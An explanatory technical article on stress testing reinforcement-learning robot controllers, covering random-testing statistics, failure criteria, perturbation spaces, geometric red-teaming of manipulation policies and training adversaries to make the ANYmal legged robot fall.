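# Stress testing reinforcement-learning policies: finding failures outside the training distribution and using them to improve the policy

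## What stress testing adds to ordinary evaluation

A stress test of a robot controller is a search for conditions in which the controller fails. Ordinary evaluation runs the controller many times under expected conditions and measures how often it succeeds. A walking robot that stays upright in 99.9% of its trials may still fall every time on one combination of slope, friction and load, and random trials may never include that combination. This problem is worst for controllers that engineers have trained rather than programmed, because there are no written rules that engineers could check for such failures.

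### Policies and the conditions they train on

Many of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. Paudel (2022) gives the standard framework in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*. At each moment the robot is in some state, such as a set of joint angles and speeds, and takes an action, such as applying a torque to each motor. The action leads to a new state, partly by chance, and the robot receives a numerical reward. The designers choose the formula for the reward, for example adding points for every meter forward and subtracting points for a fall. The policy is the rule that determines what the robot does in every state, and training adjusts it to make the expected total reward as large as possible. Real robots seldom know their full state, so the policy has to work from camera images and noisy sensor readings.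 A rollout, often called an "episode" in the literature, is one complete run of a policy from a starting condition to success, failure or time-out.

Rare failures barely change a policy's expected reward. Suppose a successful rollout earns 100 points, a fall earns none, and the policy always falls in one condition out of 10,000. Its average is 99.99 points. Fixing the fault would raise the average by only 0.01 points, so training is very unlikely to correct it, and an evaluator who looks at the average will almost certainly miss it.

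The training distribution is the range and frequency of the conditions that occurred during training, and it determines which conditions are rare. For robots, these conditions mostly come from a simulator, where trials are fast and inexpensive and a fall breaks nothing. Learning methods assume that the conditions of use come from the same distribution. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. It may be visual (new lighting, a different tabletop) or structural (a corridor with an unfamiliar layout), and Paudel notes that it can degrade a robot's performance enough to make it dangerous. The best-known case is the reality gap between a simulator and the physical world. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) describes the usual result as a policy that has learned what is built into its simulator and does badly on tasks that are even slightly different.

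Domain randomization is the common remedy. Engineers train the policy in a simulation where friction, mass, sensor noise, colors and other properties are drawn at random for each rollout, hoping that the real world will be just another variation. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) traces the practice to two 2017 papers, one by Sadeghi and Levine and the other by Tobin and colleagues. It also notes that random draws don't control difficulty, and that as the number of possible combinations grows, the solvable share tends to shrink until impossible or overly hard cases dominate training.

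A second weakness is that randomization rarely produces combinations of extreme values. Suppose the policy fails only when five independent quantities each lie in the worst tenth of their range. That happens in one draw out of 100,000. These cases are inside the training distribution, but the policy gets little practice on them, and an evaluation that draws from the same distribution will test them just as rarely.

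### Three different questions

People who ask whether a policy is reliable may want to know how well it does on average, whether it can fail within some stated limits, or how likely it is to fail. Answering each question requires a different procedure.

Standard evaluation estimates a policy's average performance by running it under randomly drawn conditions and taking the mean. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind article, points out that the usual practice of training on one set of data and testing on another can reveal only average performance, and that worst-case performance needs separate work.

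Engineers use failure search, also called falsification, to check whether a failure exists. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding any disturbances $x$ in a rollout for which the resulting course of events $f(x)$ lies outside $\psi$, the set of courses that count as safe. The optimizer or second policy that chooses which disturbances to try is called the adversary. The search is hard because $x$ is usually a whole sequence of disturbances. With ten possible pushes at each of 100 time steps, there are $10^{100}$ sequences.

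How probable failure is depends on one more ingredient, a distribution $p(x)$ that describes how often each disturbance occurs in use. The failure probability is the total weight that $p(x)$ places on failing disturbances:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the average weights disturbances by how often they naturally occur. Corso and colleagues place another task between search and estimation, finding the most likely failure, which is the failing $x$ with the largest $p(x)$. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026, is organized around the same division.

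Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur are different tasks, and the result of one is a poor substitute for the result of the other. A search may find a severe crash in conditions that occur once in a century, which reveals little about the overall failure rate. Even a reliable estimate of one failure in a million rollouts doesn't identify anything for an engineer to repair. The tasks also require different sampling. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) observes that a search can stop at the first failure, whereas an efficient estimate of the rate has to sample from all the ways of failing, because any it misses are left out of the total.

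### The arithmetic of random testing

The simplest way to look for failures is to run the policy in random conditions and wait. If a fraction $p$ of conditions causes failure, the chance that $n$ independent trials include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the failure probability $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 independent trials is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%, so the tester sees no failures about nine times in ten.

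After $n$ trials without a failure, the tester can usually report a 95% upper bound on the failure rate $p$, which is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 clean trials the bound is about 0.3%, which is correct but thirty times the true rate in the example.

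| Random trials | Chance of seeing a failure when 1 condition in 10,000 fails | 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.030% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.010% |

A tester can also do the calculation in reverse, choosing the lowest failure rate the test should catch and working out how many runs the test needs. *ProbTest* (2025), a paper on unit testing for programs that involve chance, does this and checks the method on reinforcement-learning policies. One policy broke the required property in about 0.2% of 100,000 runs. The test was sized to have at least a 95% chance of catching failures that occur in 0.1% or more of runs, and it caught this one in 99 of 100 repetitions.

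When a machine's failures must be very rare, the factor of three means a great deal of testing. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) considered replacing New York's taxis, which had one fatal or serious crash per 134 million miles, with a driverless fleet. Showing with 95% confidence that the new fleet is no worse would take about 400 million miles without such a crash, and 122.8 million would give only 60% confidence. Koopman and Wagner call these figures optimistic because the calculation assumes that the test miles represent later use and that faults occur randomly and independently.

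The first assumption is especially doubtful in robotics. The bound of 0.3% applies only to the distribution from which the 1,000 trials were drawn. Suppose a policy always slips on wet floors, and wet floors make up 1 in 10,000 of the simulated conditions. Its failure rate in simulation is 0.01%. In a warehouse where one floor in twenty is wet, the same policy fails at least 5% of the time. The bound also applies to only one version of the policy, so the trials must be run again after retraining.

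Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how poorly random testing finds failures in trained policies. In one task, a simulated humanoid started in a random pose and had to stand without falling; a fall meant that its head dropped below a fixed height. They trained five policies, and the median one fell once in 110,000 rollouts. At that rate, even 300,000 random rollouts, more than its training used, would have about a 6.5% chance of showing no falls. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

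Random testing may use nearly all of the testing budget on safe, uninformative cases, according to *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV. A directed search instead looks for cases where failure is more likely. Early versions of a policy fail often during training, so Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those failures to predict how likely the policy is to fail from a given starting condition. Their search drew a batch of starting conditions, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. For the median humanoid policy, the expected number of rollouts needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. On a simulated driving task, where hitting a wall counted as failure, it dropped from 1,000 to 5. The median reduction across the five policies in each task was 3,100-fold for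 the humanoid and 198-fold for driving. The humanoid search took six minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The method behind these figures relies on the final policy failing in ways related to the failures of earlier, weaker versions, and Uesato and colleagues say that it is insufficient when the two kinds of failure are entirely different. Their adversary could also choose only from conditions within the training distribution. If anything, this makes the finding more worrying, because the humanoid fell from the kind of poses it had practiced, so distribution shift does not explain the falls.

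### An early worst-case study: the mazes of 2019

An adversary can also build test conditions itself, rather than only selecting from randomly drawn ones as this kind of predictor does. An early and much simpler-looking example is *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, which Ruderman presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in May 2019. The policies it tested had to find a goal in program-generated three-dimensional mazes, which they saw from a first-person view. Policies of that period had recently reached human-level scores on these mazes, on average.

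The researchers held the policy fixed and optimized the structure of the maze to make the policy fail. Kohli and colleagues, who describe this work alongside their own, explain that an optimizer directly minimizes the policy's expected reward, using only the outcomes of rollouts and no gradients. The search found mazes in which the policy failed to reach the goal at all. Kohli and colleagues' plot of failure probabilities shows that most mazes are near the low end, while a small fraction are near 1.0, where the policy fails on practically every attempt. Random sampling almost never produced one of these mazes.

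The failing mazes were not especially hard, and a person would have found the goal easily. The failure probability stayed high even after the researchers simplified the mazes by removing many of the walls. Some failures are expected on hard mazes, but these showed a gap in what the policy had learned that the average score had not revealed.

Ruderman and colleagues also found that mazes that caused one policy to fail also caused others to fail, including some with significantly different network architectures. This transfer suggests that the failures came from something the policies had in common rather than from accidental weaknesses in each network. The distribution of training mazes is an obvious candidate, though transfer alone does not prove it is the cause. Testers can reuse one policy's failures as a first set of trials for the next with little extra work.

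These agents are now outdated, and we can infer little about current systems from their scores, but the problem still has the same form. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for testing reinforcement-learning agents with a learned simulator, also defines its targets as the configurations in which the trained agent fails. Later training may have fixed a failure recorded earlier, and a search that starts from recorded failures may get credit for repeating them. *DreamTest* therefore reruns every configuration with the final agent and counts only new failures. Uesato and colleagues had earlier tried rerunning every starting condition that had caused a failure in training. For one humanoid policy, this found no failures, although the policy still failed from other starting conditions.

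### Why a test can find a failure but cannot rule one out

A single failed rollout proves that a policy can fail, however often it succeeds elsewhere, and anyone with the simulator can rerun the recorded conditions. Corso and colleagues relate this to the distinction in logic between safety and liveness properties. A safety property says that a certain bad event never happens, so one counterexample refutes it. A liveness property says that a good event eventually happens, which no finite run can refute, since a robot that has not reached the shelf after ten minutes might still reach it later. Testers get around this by adding a deadline, so that a finite run can show a failure.

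A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because there may be no failures within the limits or the search may have been too weak to find them. According to Kohli and colleagues, many image classifiers that appeared robust against weak attacks scored essentially 0% against stronger ones. More searching raises confidence, but there are usually too many possible disturbances to try them all, and often infinitely many, so it can't show that the untried ones are safe.

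Formal verification tries to prove that a system follows a rule even on inputs nobody has tested. It analyzes whole sets of inputs instead of running the system on one at a time. One technique that Kohli and colleagues describe, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each number in the input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network can produce from those inputs. If even the worst value in the final range is acceptable, no input in the starting set can break the rule.

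Interval arithmetic can give ranges that are too wide. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, two units that each copy it, and an output equal to the first unit minus the second. The output is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it uses only the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5, even though it does. Verifiers of this kind are called sound but incomplete because they prove only true properties but can fail to prove some of them. Refinements tighten the ranges but require more computation.

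The other obstacle is size. Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such analysis. Proving that a robot will not hit a person also requires a mathematical model of its policy, body and surroundings together, and the proof applies to the real robot only to the extent that the model is accurate. Most stress tests therefore treat the policy as a black box, which the tester can run without examining its internals. This approach cannot produce a proof, but it works on almost any controller, including one that learned by imitating human demonstrations instead of from reward.

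### The steps of a stress test

Corso and colleagues break the search itself into four steps: state the safety property, choose a cost function to guide the search, choose an algorithm, and run it until it finds a counterexample or has covered enough of the space. For a robot policy that somebody intends to repair, there is work to do before and after these, and the whole sequence looks like this:

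1. Freeze the policy under test, and write down the failure criterion, the explicit test that decides whether a rollout counts as a failure.
2. Choose the perturbation space: which conditions the search may change, and how far. A result of "no failure found" refers to these limits only.
3. Pick a score that shows how close a successful rollout came to failing, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. Without one, the search has little to go on until it hits its first failure.
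4. Choose a search method and a budget of rollouts, and run random testing on the same budget for comparison. Random shoves may never topple a walking robot that a well-timed series would.
5. Run each reported failure again on the frozen policy, and check that success was possible in those conditions. A robot that cannot climb a vertical wall has not revealed a fault.
6. Sort the failures that remain into failure modes, groups that share a cause or a pattern of behavior. A hundred falls on the same wet patch are one finding.
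7. Estimate how often the failures would occur in use. Because the search favored bad conditions on purpose, its raw failure count is not a rate; the estimate needs either fresh random trials or a correction such as importance sampling, which reweights the results.
8. Reproduce the important failures on the physical robot, as some of them will be products of the simulator.
9. Retrain the policy on the failures, or give it a means of adapting while it runs. Then search again from the beginning, and include conditions that the old policy handled well, because retraining can introduce regression faults, new failures in places where there were none.

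## Defining a failure and choosing which conditions to vary

A search for failures will return many rollouts that nobody would call failures if the failure criterion is vague, and many tests that no robot could pass if the perturbation space is too wide.

### Writing a failure criterion

A program should be able to apply the failure criterion to the record of a rollout without human judgment. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses three such criteria. A simulated two-legged walker fails if it falls within 300 time steps. A small car that must rock its way out of a valley fails if it has not passed a marked position after 200 steps. A simulated self-driving car fails if it collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. The self-driving rule covers two events of very different severity, so the tester should record which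 one occurred.

Some failures depend on more than one moment. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines instantaneous, cumulative and conditional criteria. An instantaneous criterion flags a single event, such as the gripper hitting a glass. A cumulative one flags more than a set number of events, so one light knock passes but ten do not. A conditional one flags two events in order, such as a robot putting a plastic bowl on a stove and then turning the stove on. The paper tests vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In some rollouts the robot completed its task but also did something unsafe, which a check for task completion alone would miss. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) studies only successful rollouts, to find degraded behavior that the success rate may hide.

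*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) separates functional faults, in which the policy breaks a requirement such as avoiding collisions, from reward faults, in which the total reward falls below a threshold. Counting only reward faults takes less work, because the training code already calculates the reward, but it can miss functional faults and flag rollouts that break no requirement. For example, a car whose reward depends on arrival time can earn more by driving through stop signs. A car that gains reward above 60 miles per hour and loses it below that speed will score badly at a steady 25, even if it never hits anything.

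A search for low reward can also miss failures. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The reward for such controllers mostly measures how closely the robot follows its speed commands, and an adversary trained to minimize that reward did not make the robot fall.

### What a test can vary

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes in test conditions by whether they affect the images the policy receives, its instruction, or the motion needed for success. A new tablecloth changes only the images, while a heavier carrot changes only the motion, because weight isn't visible. Moving the carrot changes both the images and the motion. The taxonomy has 22 categories, called axes.

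Other work concentrates on a few kinds of change. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the shapes of objects. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene with 25 numbers, including those for object positions, colors, and the placement of the camera and light.

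| Condition | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Where each object stands on the table | Zhao and colleagues |
| Physics | An object's mass, or the friction of a surface | Gao and colleagues |
| Sensor error | A wrong estimate of the robot's tilt | Shi and colleagues |
| Commands | A sudden order to turn | Shi and colleagues |
| Outside forces | A push on the body or a foot | Shi and colleagues |
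| Object shape | A plug with a slightly bent casing | Goel and colleagues |
| Lighting and camera | A lamp or camera in a new position | Zhao and colleagues |
| Instruction | "Put the orange object on the plate" instead of "put carrot on plate" | Gao and colleagues |

The tester also has to decide whether a change happens before or during a rollout, because results for one are a poor guide to results for the other. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) extends LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before a rollout and 20 made during it. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the target location for an object was changed before the rollout, but in only 29.2% when it was changed during the rollout. The opposite was true of camera changes, where the policy succeeded in 6.3% of rollouts when the camera was changed before the rollout and 60.8%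 when it was changed during it.

### Setting limits from field data

Each condition needs a limit on its size. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-newton push on a 50-kilogram robot, which is so unrealistic that the resulting fall would reveal nothing useful about the controller.

Measurements from the real robot give better limits. ANYmal, a legged robot, estimates its tilt from noisy motion sensors. Shi and colleagues compared this estimate with motion-capture data while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at almost 3°, so they let their adversary add errors of up to 3°. They did not perturb the joint-angle readings because modern joint sensors have negligible errors. The 3° limit is fairly modest, since tilt errors grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot.

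The robot fell, both in simulation and in reality, when the adversary could add up to 3° of error, but it stayed up when the researchers scaled the attack down to 2°. A different sequence of errors within 2° might still make the robot fall, so this result does not prove that the controller is safe at that limit.

Disturbances also need a limit on how fast they change. Adversaries tend to flip a disturbance back and forth between its two extremes, which real estimation errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues limited each change to a tenth of the maximum value per 0.02-second time step. The tilt error can therefore change by at most 0.3° per step, so it takes at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its maximum of 3°.

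Setting a separate limit for each condition can still allow unrealistic combinations. Tilt errors and pushes may each be common, but the largest tilt error may never occur with the strongest push. If the logs show this, the tester can add a limit on the combination. If the logs come only from easy conditions, limits based on them will be too narrow for harder ones.

### Three ways to leave the training distribution

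A condition can lie outside the training distribution because a value is outside the trained range, or because values within the range occur in a combination or order that training didn't include. For example, if a walking robot trains on floors with friction between 0.5 and 1.0, a floor with friction 0.3 is outside the range. The usual fix is to widen the training range, if the robot is physically able to walk on the slipperier floors.

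Whether a value is outside the training range depends on the policy. LIBERO's demonstrations show each task in almost the same layout. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, moved the target objects and found that the success of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units. The newer π0.5 tolerated displacements of up to about 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, trained a policy on demonstrations with the objects rearranged all over the table, so displaced objects were a normal part of its training. It still succeeded in 86.5% of rollouts when the target was 28 centimeters from its usual place.

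Untrained combinations arise when training varies one thing at a time. Suppose the walking robot practices on slippery floors without a load, and carries loads only on floors with good grip. A heavy load on a slippery floor is then new, although the robot has trained with each separately. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this case "combinatorial interpolation" and notes that varying the factors together in training makes generalization easier. The same problem occurs with instructions. One VLA that Zhou and colleagues tested could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

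Untrained sequences are harder to cover because there are so many. Shi and colleagues trained a walking policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, then trained an adversary with the same maximum force, and the robot still fell. Suppose a fall requires ten pushes in a row, each from a specific quarter of all directions. Random pushes will produce that sequence about once in a million attempts ($4^{10}$ is 1,048,576), even though each individual push is ordinary.

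Real failures can involve both a combination of disturbances and the order in which they occur. Shi and colleagues tested a controller that had been used at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. They gave the adversary control of commands, tilt errors or forces on the feet. Within the limits set for each, no single one caused a fall, but any two together did. The adversary also chose the timing, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the combination from the effect of the order.

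The boundary is not always sharp, because a combination that random draws could have produced may still have been too rare for the policy to learn from. The tester can check this against a log of the conditions drawn in training.

### Excluding impossible tests

A search that rewards failure will come to favor conditions in which no policy could succeed. Testers want feasible failures, which occur in conditions where success was possible, but they usually can't check feasibility directly in a complicated scene. Each available indirect method discards some real faults along with the infeasible failures.

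One method is to run a second strong policy in the same conditions. In a comparison of search methods, Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if an independently trained policy completed the task. The second policy's success is good evidence that the task was possible, but if it also fails, the task may still have been possible, because both policies may have the same weakness. This is a serious concern because the mazes that Ruderman and colleagues found to make one policy fail also made others fail.

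In Kang and colleagues' driving test, the policy under test failed in 7.2% of random conditions and the checking policy failed in 2.5%. If the checking policy failed only in conditions where the tested policy also failed, the check would discard about a third of the tested policy's failures, including some real ones as well as some from conditions that are impossible to handle. The share could be higher among the difficult conditions that a search tends to select.

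Another method is to repair the scene. Zhao and colleagues use constrained optimization to find the smallest change that makes the scene match the instruction again, for example moving a bowl back toward a plate when the instruction refers to the bowl next to the plate. Repair enforces only the rules that somebody wrote down, so a repaired scene may still be impossible for another reason. It can also remove a real failure by replacing an unusual but possible scene with an easier one.

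The tester can also drop every condition in which the policy never succeeds. Zhao and colleagues do this partly because they need successful rollouts for retraining. This filter takes little compute and needs no second policy, but it removes the policy's most consistent failures. For example, it would remove most of the failing mazes found by Ruderman and colleagues. It can also drop, by chance, conditions in which the policy sometimes succeeds. Zhao and colleagues run four rollouts per scene, and a policy that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all four about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$).

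People can check the tests instead. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes a six-round human review of all 1,648 of its task variants, covering 19,776 rollouts that ran for more than 82 hours in total. That is practical for a fixed set of tests, but a search may try thousands of new conditions for each policy, so people can review only the failures it reports. Failures that no check can settle should be kept on a separate list for later review rather than deleted, because a task that hasn't been proven possible may still be possible.

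### Geometric Red-Teaming: building a space of object shapes

Object shape is difficult to vary because a computer model of an object has many surface points, and moving them all at random would produce spikes and holes. Goel and colleagues let the search move a few points, called handles, while others, called anchors, stay fixed. A solver then computes a smooth surface that fits both, so moving a handle on a bottle bends the bottle's side.

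A person or a vision-language model can choose the handles. The model receives four views of the object marked with 25 numbered points and proposes groups of points to move. It then ranks these groups by whether similar objects exist in the real world and whether the change is likely to make the policy fail. The model did poorly on specialized parts such as USB connectors, but a person can choose the handles for those.

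The search tests ten shapes per round in simulation, keeps those with the lowest success, and shifts a random half of their handles to make the next ten. After ten rounds it returns the worst shape. This takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics card.

To keep the shapes close to the original, the tester can also set a budget $\tau$ for the average movement of the $M$ handles, where $d_i$ is the displacement of handle $i$:

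$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert d_i\rVert \le \tau$$

If a shape's average displacement exceeds the budget, the program shrinks all its displacements by the same factor. With a budget of 2 millimeters and an average of 5, it multiplies each displacement by 0.4. Limiting the average still permits large local changes, since one of ten handles could move 20 millimeters if the others stayed in place.

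The tests covered a pretrained network that chooses grasps, and reinforcement-learning policies that insert a plug or open a drawer. A grasp succeeded only if the object stayed in the gripper during a lift and a 10-centimeter sideways shake. The plug had to end within 3 millimeters of the socket's base, with matching points on the two parts close together. The drawer task's score was the distance the drawer opened, which the search used to measure how close each attempt came to failure. The table gives relative drops, so a fall from 90% to 45% success is listed as a 50% drop.

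| Task | Drop without a movement budget | Drop with a movement budget |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a plug, using measured positions | 74% | 61% |
| Inserting a plug, using a 3D scan | 72% | 43% |

In the grasping task, random shape changes made with the same handles caused a 65% drop, compared with 76% for changes found by the search. Most of the effect therefore came from choosing to vary shape at all, rather than from the search.

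The failures also occurred on real robots. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two of the altered plugs and tried each 40 times. The success rate was 90% with the ordinary plug, but 22.5% and 55% with the altered ones. In 20 trials per object, grasping success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

They then retrained a separate copy of the insertion policy for each altered plug, using both that plug and the ordinary one. In simulation, success rose from 25% to 87.8% on one altered plug and from 45% to 93.8% on the other. On the real robot, it reached 90% and 82.5%. These results also show that both altered plugs can be inserted.

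Goel and colleagues describe performance on the ordinary plug as preserved, but success on it in simulation fell from 96% to 87.5% after retraining on the first altered plug, which suggests a regression fault. They tested the retrained policies on the same altered shapes used for retraining, so the results do not show whether the policies would cope with new ones.

### Searching compared with a fixed list of changes

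A fixed perturbation suite applies the same list of changes to every policy. *LIBERO-PRO* changes objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. It limits the size of each change and never combines a changed task with other changes, because some of those combinations would be impossible. Zhou and colleagues found that VLAs with over 90% success on LIBERO dropped to nearly zero when positions or tasks changed. Some reached for objects that were no longer there and made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

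An overall average can hide such a result. Singh and Kanjilal point out that OpenVLA solves none of the *LIBERO-PRO* tests with changed positions or tasks, but still scores 0.52 overall because it does well on the others. By November 2026 their own policy averaged 0.55 on those two kinds of test, while the best of the earlier VLAs they compared averaged 0.11.

Even a fixed suite needs careful specification. On *LIBERO-PRO*'s public leaderboard, π0.5 averages 0.01 on changed tasks, but it averages 0.26 in a re-evaluation, cited by Singh and Kanjilal, that took the instruction from the changed task's own file. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) examines a similar problem in LIBERO-Plus, a suite of 10,030 altered tasks, by running the same tasks with the original instructions and with repaired ones.

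Developers can also train a policy for a fixed test suite. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reproduces LIBERO-Plus leaderboard results in which a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data scores 79.6%. This version averages 59.2% on the changes that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* makes before a rollout, while a version trained only on the original LIBERO tasks averages 59.3%. The extra training does not appear to have improved robustness in general.

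Gao and colleagues applied their taxonomy to a real robot arm, using four tasks and 55 changes from 13 of the 22 axes. They ran each policy five times per condition, stopping each run at success, at a dangerous or unrecoverable state, or after 100 time steps. Five trials give only a rough estimate for any single condition, because a policy that succeeds 45% of the time will still fail all five about 5% of the time. Averages over many conditions are more reliable. The taxonomy covers only one change at a time, so tests based on it would miss failures like ANYmal's, which required two kinds of disturbance together.

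Fixed suites work well for comparing policies, because every policy is tested under the same conditions and people can check those conditions in advance. A search adapts to one policy and can find combinations and sequences that nobody listed, but two policies' results are comparable only if the search was equally thorough for both. A tester can use a taxonomy to choose what to vary, run a fixed suite to find which changes matter, and then search combinations of those changes.

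### A specification for a walking robot

The specification below is for testing ANYmal on flat ground. The numerical limits on disturbances come from Shi and colleagues. A tester would adjust the entries marked "example" to suit the robot's job. The failure test uses the robot's true tilt, as recorded by the simulator, because the adversary can corrupt the robot's own estimate.

| Item | Specification | Basis |
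|---|---|---|
| Policy under test | One saved version of the walking controller, with no further learning | Example |
| Rollout | 20 seconds of walking on flat ground | Example |
| Failure criterion | The robot's body hits anything, or its true tilt exceeds 60° | Fall or body collision from Shi and colleagues; 60° is an example |
| Speed commands | −0.5 to 0.5 m/s forward and sideways; −0.5 to 0.5 rad/s turning | Shi and colleagues |
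| Error in estimated orientation | −3° to 3° in roll, pitch and yaw | Shi and colleagues |
| Outside forces | −15 to 15 newtons on the feet | Shi and colleagues |
| Largest change per 0.02 s | 0.05 m/s, 0.05 rad/s, 0.3° and 1.5 newtons | Shi and colleagues |
| Held fixed | Joint-angle readings, floor friction and load | Joint readings from Shi and colleagues; the rest are examples |
| Score for near misses | Largest true tilt during the rollout | Example |
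| Feasibility check | Replay the disturbances on a second controller; list shared failures as unresolved | Example |
| Tests to repeat on the real robot | Failures caused by commands and orientation errors alone, because the simulated forces are hard to reproduce | Shi and colleagues |

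## Training an adversary to find damaging sequences of disturbances

The ANYmal specification allows an enormous number of disturbance sequences. A 20-second rollout has 1,000 time steps of 0.02 seconds, and at each step the tester can choose three speed commands and three orientation errors. That makes 6,000 numbers, not counting any forces on the feet. A tester can search this space by training a second policy that observes the robot and picks each disturbance in turn. This policy learns by trial and error, as the walking controller does, but it is rewarded for making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues applied this method to ANYmal in 2024, in simulation and on the real robot.

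### How the adversary learns

The controller stays frozen while the adversary trains. At every time step the adversary, a small neural network, receives the same observations as the controller and outputs a disturbance within the set limits. The simulator applies the disturbance, the controller reacts, and the adversary receives a reward. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, then adjusts the adversary's weights $\theta$ to maximize

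$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\lVert\theta^i\rVert_\infty$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ equals 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for each step the robot stays up. It therefore gets the highest reward by making the robot fall early. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight.

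Every rollout without a fall costs the same, so the auxiliary reward $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ supplies a score for near misses:

$$r_t^{\text{aux}} = c_{\text{orient}}\, g_z + c_{\text{shake}}\left(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2\right) + c_{\text{torque}}\sum_j \max\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}}-1\right)$$

The posture measure $g_z$ is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as the robot tips over. The body rolls at speed $\omega_x$ and pitches at speed $\omega_y$. The last term adds up how far the torque $\tau_j$ at each joint exceeds its soft limit, as a fraction of that limit.

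To train the adversary to cause falls, Shi and colleagues set the three weights to 0.1, 0.05 and 5. When the robot stands upright and still, the adversary receives −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 points per step. If the robot leans 60° while rolling at 2 radians per second, with one joint 10% over its limit, the adversary receives −1 − 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.35 points. The robot has not fallen, but the higher score steers training toward disturbances that put it in this kind of state. Unlike adaptive stress testing, a related method that looks for the most probable failure, this objective does not reward the adversary for choosing disturbances that are common in practice.

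The final term of the objective is the smoothness penalty, which discourages the adversary from flipping disturbances between their extremes. Each factor $\lVert\theta^i\rVert_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one unit of layer $i$. For common types of network, the product of these factors limits how much a change in the input can change the output. If a network has two layers with factors of 3 and 2, the product is 6, so changing every input by at most 0.01 changes each output by at most 0.06. Most of a robot's state changes little in 0.02 seconds, so an adversary with a small product tends to produce disturbances that build up and fade gradually. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

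### Why the adversary needs its own reward

A zero-sum adversary, whose reward is the negative of the controller's, failed to make ANYmal fall because a fall ends the rollout, and with it the penalties for walking badly. Suppose a stumbling robot loses 2 points per step. It loses 1,000 points if it stumbles for 500 steps, but only 100 if it falls after 50. The adversary therefore gets more reward by keeping the robot stumbling than by knocking it over. Shi and colleagues saw this pattern, with poor speed tracking and high torques but no falls.

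They also removed parts of their own objective to find out which ones mattered:

| Reward given to the adversary | Training iterations until it converged | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 240 | Yes |
| Without the posture and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| Without the torque term | 720 | Yes |
| Without the penalty for a robot that stays up | 280 | No |
| Negative of the controller's reward | 320 | No |

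The auxiliary terms made the search two to three times faster, but only the penalty for the robot staying up was essential. Without it, the adversary probably had the same incentive as in the zero-sum case, since it could earn reward for shaking the robot only until the robot fell.

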